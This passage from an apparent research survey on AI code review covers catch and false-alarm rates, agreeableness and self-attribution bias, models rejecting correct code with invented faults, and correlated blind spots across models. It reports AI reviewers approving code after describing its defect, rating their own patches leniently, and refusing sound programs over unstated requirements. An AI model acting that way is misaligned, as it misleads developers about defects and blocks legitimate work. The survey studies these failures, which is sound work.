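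These results don't necessarily hold for a newer model. The comprehensive prompt gave Opus 5 no overall benefit, perhaps because the model already wrote long reviews. A newer model can also miss bugs that the older one caught, even when its average recall is higher. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that teams retest a reviewer whenever they change its model, ideally on bugs from their own repositories.

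### AI-written code

CRBugBench's changes date from 2015 to 2026, so many of them predate coding agents. The benchmark doesn't separate AI-written from human-written changes, so its results may not hold for AI-written code.

In an experiment at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues collected an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed as correct, some on code written by Codex and some on human-written code. They had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the same changes under different compute limits and measured how many of the known problems it found.

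The reviewer found a large share of the severe problems even with a small fraction of the computation that it took to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code as computation decreased. A team that cuts computation for review may therefore miss more bugs in the AI-written code that nobody has read.

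The reason for the gap is uncertain. Codex's mistakes may be subtler than people's, or the reviewer may miss the same problems as the author because both use the same underlying model. The test set could also contribute. It includes only problems that an earlier AI reviewer noticed and a person confirmed, and these may differ between Codex's code and people's code. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many of the bugs missed by the earlier reviewer would be caught.

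Figures from everyday use also suggest this, though less clearly. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. An author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so these percentages only roughly indicate the reviewer's precision.

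### Sound changes and false alarms

Every task in CRBugBench contains a known bug, so the benchmark can't show how often a reviewer rejects sound work. Its reviewers also write findings without approving or rejecting anything. It therefore measures recall, but not the catch rate, the false alarm rate or the approval rate.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) fills part of this gap with an experiment that includes both correct and defective changes. Three Claude models reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming problems, but stricter tests and a later check of every label classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read and run the code, and had to pass or fail each change.

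| Reviewer | Catch rate at low, medium and high effort | False alarm rate at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33%, 53%, 55% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35%, 40%, 51% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22%, 36%, 49% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

At medium or high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected about half of the wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones. Its verdicts depended on the quality of the code, so it wasn't rubber-stamping. But if one change in six were wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django changes that pass the original tests, about one in eleven of the changes it approved at medium effort would still be wrong.

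Some low-effort reviews look like rubber-stamping. Opus 5.5 approved 18 changes at low effort without generating any of the reasoning that usually precedes its answer, and 6 of those approvals were wrong. None of the three models rejected a change without such reasoning.

The results also show why recall on CRBugBench can't be used as a catch rate. Across all settings, the reviewers approved wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of those approvals, the reviewer had described the defect that the stricter tests exposed.

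Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The report clearly required it for only six, and Opus 5.5 rejected five of those at medium and high effort. The catch rates in the table may therefore be too low, but six cases are too few for a better estimate, and Opus 5.5 itself judged what each report required. The study covers a single project. Shen also develops a coding tool that uses this kind of review gate.

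The experiment measures wrong verdicts, but a developer also loses time to wrong findings. Lin and colleagues studied developers' responses to CodeRabbit's reviews and found that the developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews. The most common reason, in 43.3% of rejections (about a quarter of all the reviews), was that the reported problem didn't exist. Most of the other rejected reviews were about something real that the developer had chosen deliberately or didn't want to change.

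A finding can be correct even if it isn't in the answer key. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search whole repositories for bugs and compared the results with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched, but a panel of other models confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings as real bugs, and a person's grading mostly agreed. Searching a whole repository differs from reviewing one change, but the result suggests that many of the extra findings in Opus 5's long reviews could be correct.

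A reviewer can also write useful comments and still miss the bug that matters. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 Python changes, each with one known defect. AI judges considered 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third, far below Opus 5's score on CRBugBench, probably in part because the models in *CR-Bench-v2* were older and worked with simpler tools. The two benchmarks also contain different bugs, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

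### Whether people still need to review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review redundant. He presents no new experiment. He reasons that agents can serve every purpose of review, from finding bugs to spreading knowledge within a team, faster and more cheaply than people can. He also considers it a dead end to have agents write the code while people remain the required reviewers, because people can't keep up with the volume. They approve long, plausible diffs because checking them properly takes too much effort, so their approval gives only an appearance of safety.

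He would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. He considers an agent's approval sufficient for the "vast majority" of changes, including small features, bug fixes and updates to outside libraries.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports letting agents work unattended only on narrow, low-stakes changes. For consequential changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. Pereira and colleagues likewise advise teams to use agents to assist human reviewers rather than to decide what merges. So both sides would let agents handle some changes alone and keep people for the riskiest, but they disagree about the ordinary work in between.

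CRBugBench partly supports Monperrus on bug detection. Opus 5 found most of the bugs that had escaped human review. Adding the bugs that human reviewers caught would raise its recall by about 10 percentage points, from 71.9% to 82.1%, compared with about 20 points for Opus 4.6. But without the human reviewers, the share of known bugs that get through would still rise by more than half, from 17.9% to 28.1%.

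Whether that justifies the work depends on the project. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes contain a bug, and every bug a reviewer finds stops the change. Opus 5 alone would let through 1.4 defective changes, and Opus 5 with human reviewers 0.9, so people would have to read about 200 changes to stop one more bug. That may be too much work for a page layout that someone can correct the next day, but well worth doing for the online shop's permission check. The calculation also overstates how many bugs the agent would stop, since it ignores the drop on proprietary code and the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment who described a defect and approved the change anyway.

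CRBugBench also doesn't address Monperrus's objection that people rubber-stamp AI-written code. Its human reviewers examined changes from as far back as 2015, when they had fewer changes to read and a colleague had usually written them. If people now check agents' work less carefully, their reviews may add fewer than 10 points.

Monperrus's claim that agents can serve every purpose of review has weaker support. Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems on CRBugBench. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of agents' comments concerned bugs or code improvements, while people also asked for explanations, discussed tests and passed on knowledge. Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations on demand and that architecture belongs in separate design reviews. Both arrangements are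 plausible, but a team would have to set them up before dropping human review. He also acknowledges that informal exchanges between colleagues might suffer.

Monperrus also cites coding agents' success on SWE-bench, but that benchmark measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes a set of tests, which is a different skill from reviewing code. Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of the passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified fail stricter tests. An earlier draft of Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* leaves to future research how well agents detect bugs compared with people, as well as the risk that several agents fail in the same way.

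To guard against missed bugs, he proposes approving a change only if several agents, perhaps based on different models, all agree. Yang and colleagues didn't test this rule, because they merged lists of findings instead of requiring agreement. But the small gains from merging suggest that additional agents often miss the same bugs. In the Selenium task, every model accepted the faulty condition, so requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't have stopped it.

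The same case shows a problem with his plan for calling in a person, which relies partly on agents to flag their own uncertainty. A reviewer that accepts a false description has no reason to report doubt. It is safer to decide when to call in a person based on features a team can observe before the review, such as the size of the diff or whether the change touches customers' data. A "bug fix" label is a poor reason to skip human review, since CRBugBench's reviewers were less likely to catch bugs in bug fixes than in new features.

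*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories. Among those with any recorded review, agents were the only reviewers in 59% of cases, and people were the only reviewers in 10%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share without human review is probably lower.

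## Why reviewers approve faulty code and reject correct code

A reviewing agent can approve a defective change because it never looked at the faulty code, misjudged it, trusted the author's account, or leaned towards agreement. Reviewers also reject correct code, and using a stricter prompt to correct a lenient reviewer can make it do so more often.

### Four causes of a wrong approval

Yang and colleagues found that reviewers that missed a bug on CRBugBench had usually opened the faulty file. However, those reviewers ran at or near their highest effort settings, and a reviewer can open a file without tracing what its code does.

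Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. A wrong verdict is an error if the model lacked the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work, and a bias if something irrelevant to quality swayed it, such as a confident tone or a claim that most people agree. To measure bias, they take cases the model judged correctly, change only the irrelevant feature, and count how many verdicts change.

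In the online shop, a reviewer might work through the page-count formula and get the remainder wrong, or it might accept the formula because it trusts the author's claim in the description that it works for any number of orders. The second kind of failure seems to have occurred in the Selenium task on CRBugBench, where every model accepted a condition that didn't match its comment. Text inside a change can mislead a reviewer whether or not anyone intended it to.

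Each cause tends to leave a different trace in the review record, and a team can often test a suspected cause by rerunning the review with one thing changed.

| Cause of the wrong approval | Possible trace in the record | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer did not look | The log shows no visit to the faulty file, or the review would fit almost any change | Raise the effort setting |
| It looked and misjudged the code | The review makes a specific false claim about what the code does | Use a stronger model, or let the reviewer run the code |
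| It trusted the author's account | The review repeats the description or a code comment as an established fact | Remove the description's claims about the result |
| It leaned towards agreement | The findings describe a serious fault, but the verdict is "approve" | Present the same change in a new session |

These traces can suggest why a review went wrong but can't prove it. An approval without findings may leave only the log as evidence, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The causes also overlap, since a reviewer that trusts the description has less reason to open other files. Because a reviewer's verdict can vary by chance, a team should repeat each version of the review several times before attributing a different verdict to the change it made.

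### Judges that accept almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how lenient models are when they check other models' comments on code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, often giving several items of feedback per program. Human experts labelled every item from six of the models as valid or invalid. An invalid item might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that isn't in the program. About 7.5% of the roughly 6,000 labelled items were invalid. Labelling the items from five of the six models took roughly 200 hours.

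The same 14 models then acted as judges. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, a corrected program and the feedback, then labelled each feedback item. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this imbalance agreeableness bias.

When most items are valid, a judge's overall accuracy hides how few invalid items it rejects. If 7.5% of items are invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time. A judge that accepts everything would do slightly better, at 92.5%.

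Suppose a judge with those two rates receives a batch of 100 items, 20 of them invalid. In the notation for code review, the defect rate *p* is 20%, the catch rate *s* is 25% and the false alarm rate *f* is 4%. The judge accepts most of the valid items and most of the invalid ones:

*approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s) = 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.768 + 0.150 = 0.918*

It therefore approves about 92% of a batch in which only 80% of the items are valid. Of the items it approves, 16% are invalid (15 of 91.8), so judging reduces the share of invalid items by only about four percentage points.

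Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest share of any model, but also 16.2% of the valid ones.

### The minority veto and the regression correction

Following the majority of several judges is a common remedy for an unreliable judge, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. Jain and colleagues accepted an item if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid, and this rule rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items. The rule was also sensitive to missing votes, because a missing label has the same effect as a refusal to accept. The judges failed to return a usable label in 9.7% of cases.

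Their alternative is a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least *n* judges call it invalid, however many others accept it. Missing labels matter much less because only explicit rejections count. The best value of *n* was four, which rejected 30.9% of the invalid items and 4.5% of the valid ones. The researchers needed human labels to find this value, so another team can't assume four is right for its own judges.

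Lowering *n* further would not solve the problem. Even if one rejection were enough, the rule would still accept the invalid items that none of the 14 judges rejected, which made up more than a quarter of all invalid items (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). It could also reject up to 42% of the valid items, since all 14 judges correctly labelled only about 58% of them.

The veto was much better at estimating what share of each model's feedback is valid without having people label it all, which is what Jain and colleagues designed it to do. Its worst estimate for the six labelled models was off by 2.8 percentage points. The majority rule's worst estimate was off by 4.8 points, even after the researchers repaired many of the missing labels, and the worst single judge was off by 17.6.

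However, a good estimate of the average doesn't require catching the invalid items. In 100 typical items, the veto wrongly accepts about five invalid ones and wrongly rejects about four valid ones, so the mistakes nearly cancel out in the total. But in code review, rejecting a sound change doesn't make up for approving a bug.

The researchers' other remedy estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it. It applies the approval-rate formula to every pairing of a feedback writer with a judge. Each of the 14 writers has a defect rate, and each of the 14 judges has a catch rate and a false alarm rate, which makes 42 unknowns. The judges' approval rates for the writers provide 196 observations, and a regression estimates the 42 values that best fit them.

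A high approval rate alone can't show whether the feedback is good or the judge is lenient. Without any human labels, the worst estimate was off by 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore penalise solutions that differ from the rates they calculated from human labels, giving the most weight to how often each judge rejects invalid items. With one labelled set, the method was about as accurate as the best veto. With five, its error on the sixth set averaged 1.2 points.

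The correction applies only to the average, so a team might estimate that about 80 of 100 items are valid without knowing which 80. It also assumes that a judge treats every author alike, which Jain and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. To use the method on code review, a team would need to label a sample of its own changes, and might have to do so again whenever it switched to a new reviewer.

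### How far feedback on student programs resembles code review

Like code reviewers, the judges had to work out what a program was supposed to do, compare that with what it did, and decide whether someone else's work on it was right. But the programs were short exercises, the judges couldn't run anything, and several of the models were already old when the study appeared.

The prompt may also have encouraged leniency. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and included an instruction to identify the changes that the assistant's corrected program made to fix the student's mistakes. This wording implies that the fix works, although the prompt also included a warning that the feedback might be invalid. Some of the judge's apparent agreeableness could therefore be trust in an author who seemed to be an expert.

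A bigger difference is that the judges assessed claims about faults, while a code reviewer assesses the code. The closest match in code review is the filter in Anthropic's reviewer, which checks candidate findings before the code's author sees them. If that filter accepted findings too readily, the reviewer would raise more false alarms rather than approve more bugs.

For these reasons, 25% is a poor estimate of how many faulty changes a current reviewing agent catches. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 could run the code and caught about half of them at medium effort. It still accepted correct changes more reliably than it rejected faulty ones, but the gap was much smaller.

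A judge that can't find a fault usually has no reason to reject the code, so a weak judge will accept most of what it sees. The imbalance therefore doesn't prove that a model is biased towards agreement either. Separating weakness from bias takes an experiment that keeps the code fixed and changes something irrelevant to its correctness.

### Judging its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models go easier on work that appears to be their own. It compared ratings of the same patch (a set of code edits) in different places in a conversation. In the baseline, a user submitted the patch in a new conversation. In another version, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the last version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

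One test used problems from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to solve. The models wrote patches for them and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

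When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as its earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. It therefore ranked a faulty patch above a correct one in about 1 in 100 comparisons in the first case and 11 in 100 in the last. The AUROC fell mostly because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for correct ones, which makes a reviewer more likely to approve faulty code.

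Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether to approve patches that all contained a security vulnerability. In one setup, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, its average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. If a team has a coding agent review its own work at the end of the same session, adding a line that says another engineer wrote the change, as OpenAI's sample prompt does, probably won't remove the bias. Reviewing the change in a new session should remove most of it. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

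The bias was also much weaker when another model had actually written the code. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. A team that tests a self-reviewing agent only on bugs that others wrote may therefore wrongly conclude that it is reliable.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks rather than the long sessions in which coding agents usually work. The bias did not appear for every combination of model and task, and they don't know what causes it. But because they changed only the presentation, their results are better evidence of a real bias than a low catch rate is.

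It is less clear how many more bugs a new session finds in practice. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them either in the session that produced them or in a new session without that history. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a repeated review in the original session.

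The new session was clearly better than the repeated review, but its lead over the single review could easily be due to chance. Song had claimed a clear advantage over both in an earlier version of the paper, but excluded one run and withdrew part of the claim after finding that the run's records might not be unedited model output.

Song's result is consistent with Khullar and colleagues'. Song inserted the errors afterwards, so they weren't the model's own mistakes, for which the bias is strongest. The evidence favours using a new session, which takes little effort, but the same model may still overlook the same bug there for other reasons.

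### Rejecting correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that models wrongly reject some correct code. They took more than 700 small Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks and paired each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models then judged, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement.

The researchers put the same requirement and code into three prompts. The first and simplest asked only for yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third and longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the HumanEval results for the three prompts in that order.

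| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98%, 100%, 100% | 26%, 59%, 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 98%, 99%, 99% | 26%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91%, 93%, 95% | 26%, 23%, 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83%, 93%, 94% | 57%, 87%, 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93%, 85%, 95% | 36%, 31%, 49% |

Even with the simplest prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no verdict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but asking for both an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct programs than the yes-or-no prompt did, on all three benchmarks.

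When GPT-4o was required to give an explanation on HumanEval, it caught the 4 of 164 buggy programs it had previously missed, but it also rejected 53 more correct ones. When it had to propose a fix as well, it rejected another 24 correct programs, and there were no more buggy ones left to catch.

Suppose 20 of every 100 changes in a project are defective and GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval apply. With the longest prompt instead of the simplest, the model would reject, on average, 0.5 more defective changes and 38 more sound ones. The approval rate would drop from about 60% to 21%, which might look like much more careful review.

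A stricter prompt makes a model reject more correct code if it lowers the threshold for rejection without improving the model's understanding of the code. The lower threshold catches more bugs only if the model had already detected some sign of them. If the model already rejects nearly all the buggy code, or detects no sign of the remaining bugs, the extra rejections mostly fall on correct code. They may not catch any additional bugs at all. On QuixBugs, Llama 3.1 wrongly rejected 31 correct programs with the longest prompt, up from 21 with the simplest, yet it missed 12 of the 40 buggy programs instead of 11.

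The order of the steps in the longest prompt fits this account. The model had to answer yes or no before it explained anything, so writing the explanation couldn't have helped it reach the verdict. But the prompt included further instructions only for a no answer, which may have suggested that faults were likely. Jin and Chen note that such a prompt can also imply different standards, for example by inviting criticism of the code's efficiency when the requirement doesn't mention efficiency.

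They didn't test a prompt that tells the model to assume the code is broken, but such a prompt could well push in the same direction.

### Invented faults and how to check them

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of correct code by the main reason the model gave, and four kinds made up 87% of them. In almost half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In the other three kinds, it added a requirement that nobody had stated, claimed a mistake at a boundary, or misread the requirement. In the shop, a reviewer might reject a correct page-count function because it doesn't handle a negative number of orders, which no customer can have. The models rarely rejected correct code over style.

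GPT-4o's explanations were also unreliable when it correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs. They identified the right type of bug in only 59% of cases. They described the right symptom in 98%, but symptoms such as "incorrect output" are so broad that naming the right one is weak evidence that the model understood the bug. A coding agent that acts on such an explanation could try to fix the wrong problem.

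Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected code that its explanation supported. In 88% of Gemini's 147, it approved code after describing a fault in it, much like the approvals in Shen and colleagues' experiment. A script could flag some of these cases by comparing each verdict with the severity of the review's findings.

These results seem to conflict with *Beyond Consensus*, which also tested GPT-4o. No judge in that study rejected more than about 16% of the valid feedback, whereas GPT-4o rejected between 26% and 73% of the correct programs on HumanEval. But accepting feedback in *Beyond Consensus* meant agreeing that a program had a fault, and rejecting a program on HumanEval meant claiming that it had one. The models in both studies may therefore have been too ready to judge programs faulty. The comparison is loose, because the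 student programs in *Beyond Consensus* really were faulty, but it suggests that a model's mistakes depend on what it has to judge and how the prompt words the question, not simply on whether the model is lenient or strict.

Jin and Chen's remedy is to test the model's proposed fix. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. If both pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an approval. It also does so if only the original passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts.

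Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced the false alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. In most cases it also let through slightly more bugs. The benchmarks' tests largely define which programs count as correct, so the filter had access to something close to the answer key. In an ordinary project, a change has usually passed the existing tests before review begins, so the filter would depend on the newly written tests and would probably help less.

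Without such a check, a reviewer that edits code directly can turn a false alarm into a real bug. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes how a model reviewing its own draft can break correct code by tidying up a delicate boundary case.

Jin and Chen's false alarm rates are too high to apply to current reviewing agents, because the programs were small functions, the models were older and couldn't run code, and some of the rejected programs may have failed a reasonable reading of a vague requirement. Their suggestion that a reviewer cite the exact requirement a program violates and give an input that shows the failure is easier to apply. For the shop, a finding that the pagination logic "seems incomplete" doesn't meet that standard, but a finding that 40 orders produce an empty third page does, and anyone can check it in a minute.

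## Whether the reviewer should be a different model

Reviewing a change in a new session removes most of a model's leniency towards its own work but doesn't give the model any new knowledge. If the coding agent that wrote the shop's page-count formula overlooked exact multiples of twenty, the same model may overlook them again as the reviewer. UT Austin's slides call this a "model-family blind spot" and recommend a reviewer from another family, such as Claude for a change written by Codex. How much that helps depends on whether the second model misses different bugs and how good a reviewer it is.

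### What shared misses cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, and a bug gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, one reviewer's miss gives no hint about the other's, and both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the bugs. If they always miss the same bugs, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*:

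*share of bugs that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)*

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195.

| Correlation | Bugs that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore more than doubles the number of bugs that get through. The last column also applies, roughly, to an author and a reviewer. The author has already overlooked every bug in a submitted change, so the reviewer has to be good at catching the kinds of bugs the author misses.

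### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently, which its supporters had mostly assumed. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

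Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a separate, heavily tested program supplying the correct answers. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 125 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

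About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones tended to be subtle. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. The students were told not to discuss the work, and programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

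Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also hypothesize that compilers and tests remove the one-off mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, code review has the same difficulty, because a change has usually passed its tests before a reviewer sees it.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its supporters still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

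Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding agents running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of the million later tests, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

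None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, so a different model can lack a blind spot that several others share. A majority vote among three programs also reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but largely by outvoting one very unreliable program. The vote couldn't remove a fault that two of the three programs had.

Both experiments are only indirect evidence about reviewers, because they concern writing code. A reviewer might catch a mistake in someone else's program that it would have made in its own.

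### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a dataset of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

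The random baseline makes this look more specific to language models than it is, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and people would choose it too. But a team choosing a reviewer still has the same problem, since a plausible mistake gets past both models whether or not their training is the cause.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. After accounting for accuracy and other features, they put the difference at only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second, so switching to another company's model may remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models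 weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

Comparing models' similarity fairly requires a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

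*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

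By contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures when 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. The weaker models often shared simple faults, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. The experiment left out the largest frontier models, and it measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answer. It is therefore unclear whether the best current models share more or fewer blind spots than older ones.

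The experiment does support mixing models. Nogueira and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and three from at least two models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made hardly any difference, so giving the same model a new role may not provide the fresh view a team hopes for. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The shop's page-count bug is an edge case, and existing tests are most likely to miss such bugs and leave them for the reviewer.

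### Checking one's own answers and other models'

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied checking directly. They had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then judge whether solutions were correct. Some solutions came from the judging model itself, some from others in its family and some from other families. The researchers measured the benefit as follows:

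*gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct*

The hypothetical reviewer in the first section raised the share of sound changes from 80% to about 92%, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and, in general, most from checking solutions from other model families. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

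None of the tasks involved code. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of using a different family, because some of the gain may come from the checker being better than the solver. A strong model that checks other families' work is often checking weaker models, whose solutions contain more mistakes, and probably more obvious ones, than its own.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other

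*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) reviewed each other's code. Each model wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The problems were published after both models' training data ended, so neither could have memorised the solutions.

Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had one attempt to return a complete program, either the draft unchanged or a corrected version, and hidden tests determined whether that program was correct.

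| Writer | Reviewer | Final programs that pass | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

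A review can fix a failing draft or cause what the researchers call a regression by breaking a working one. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts and broke 5 of the 83 that worked. GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failing drafts and broke 13 of the 106 that worked. Claude's reviews of its own drafts produced 3 fixes and 3 regressions, so the pass rate didn't change.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two arrangements tried on the same problems, to check whether such differences could be due to chance. The test ignores problems on which both arrangements passed or both failed, since those can't favour either one. Claude's review changed the outcome for 31 of GPT-5.5's drafts, 26 for the better and 5 for the worse. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 tries.

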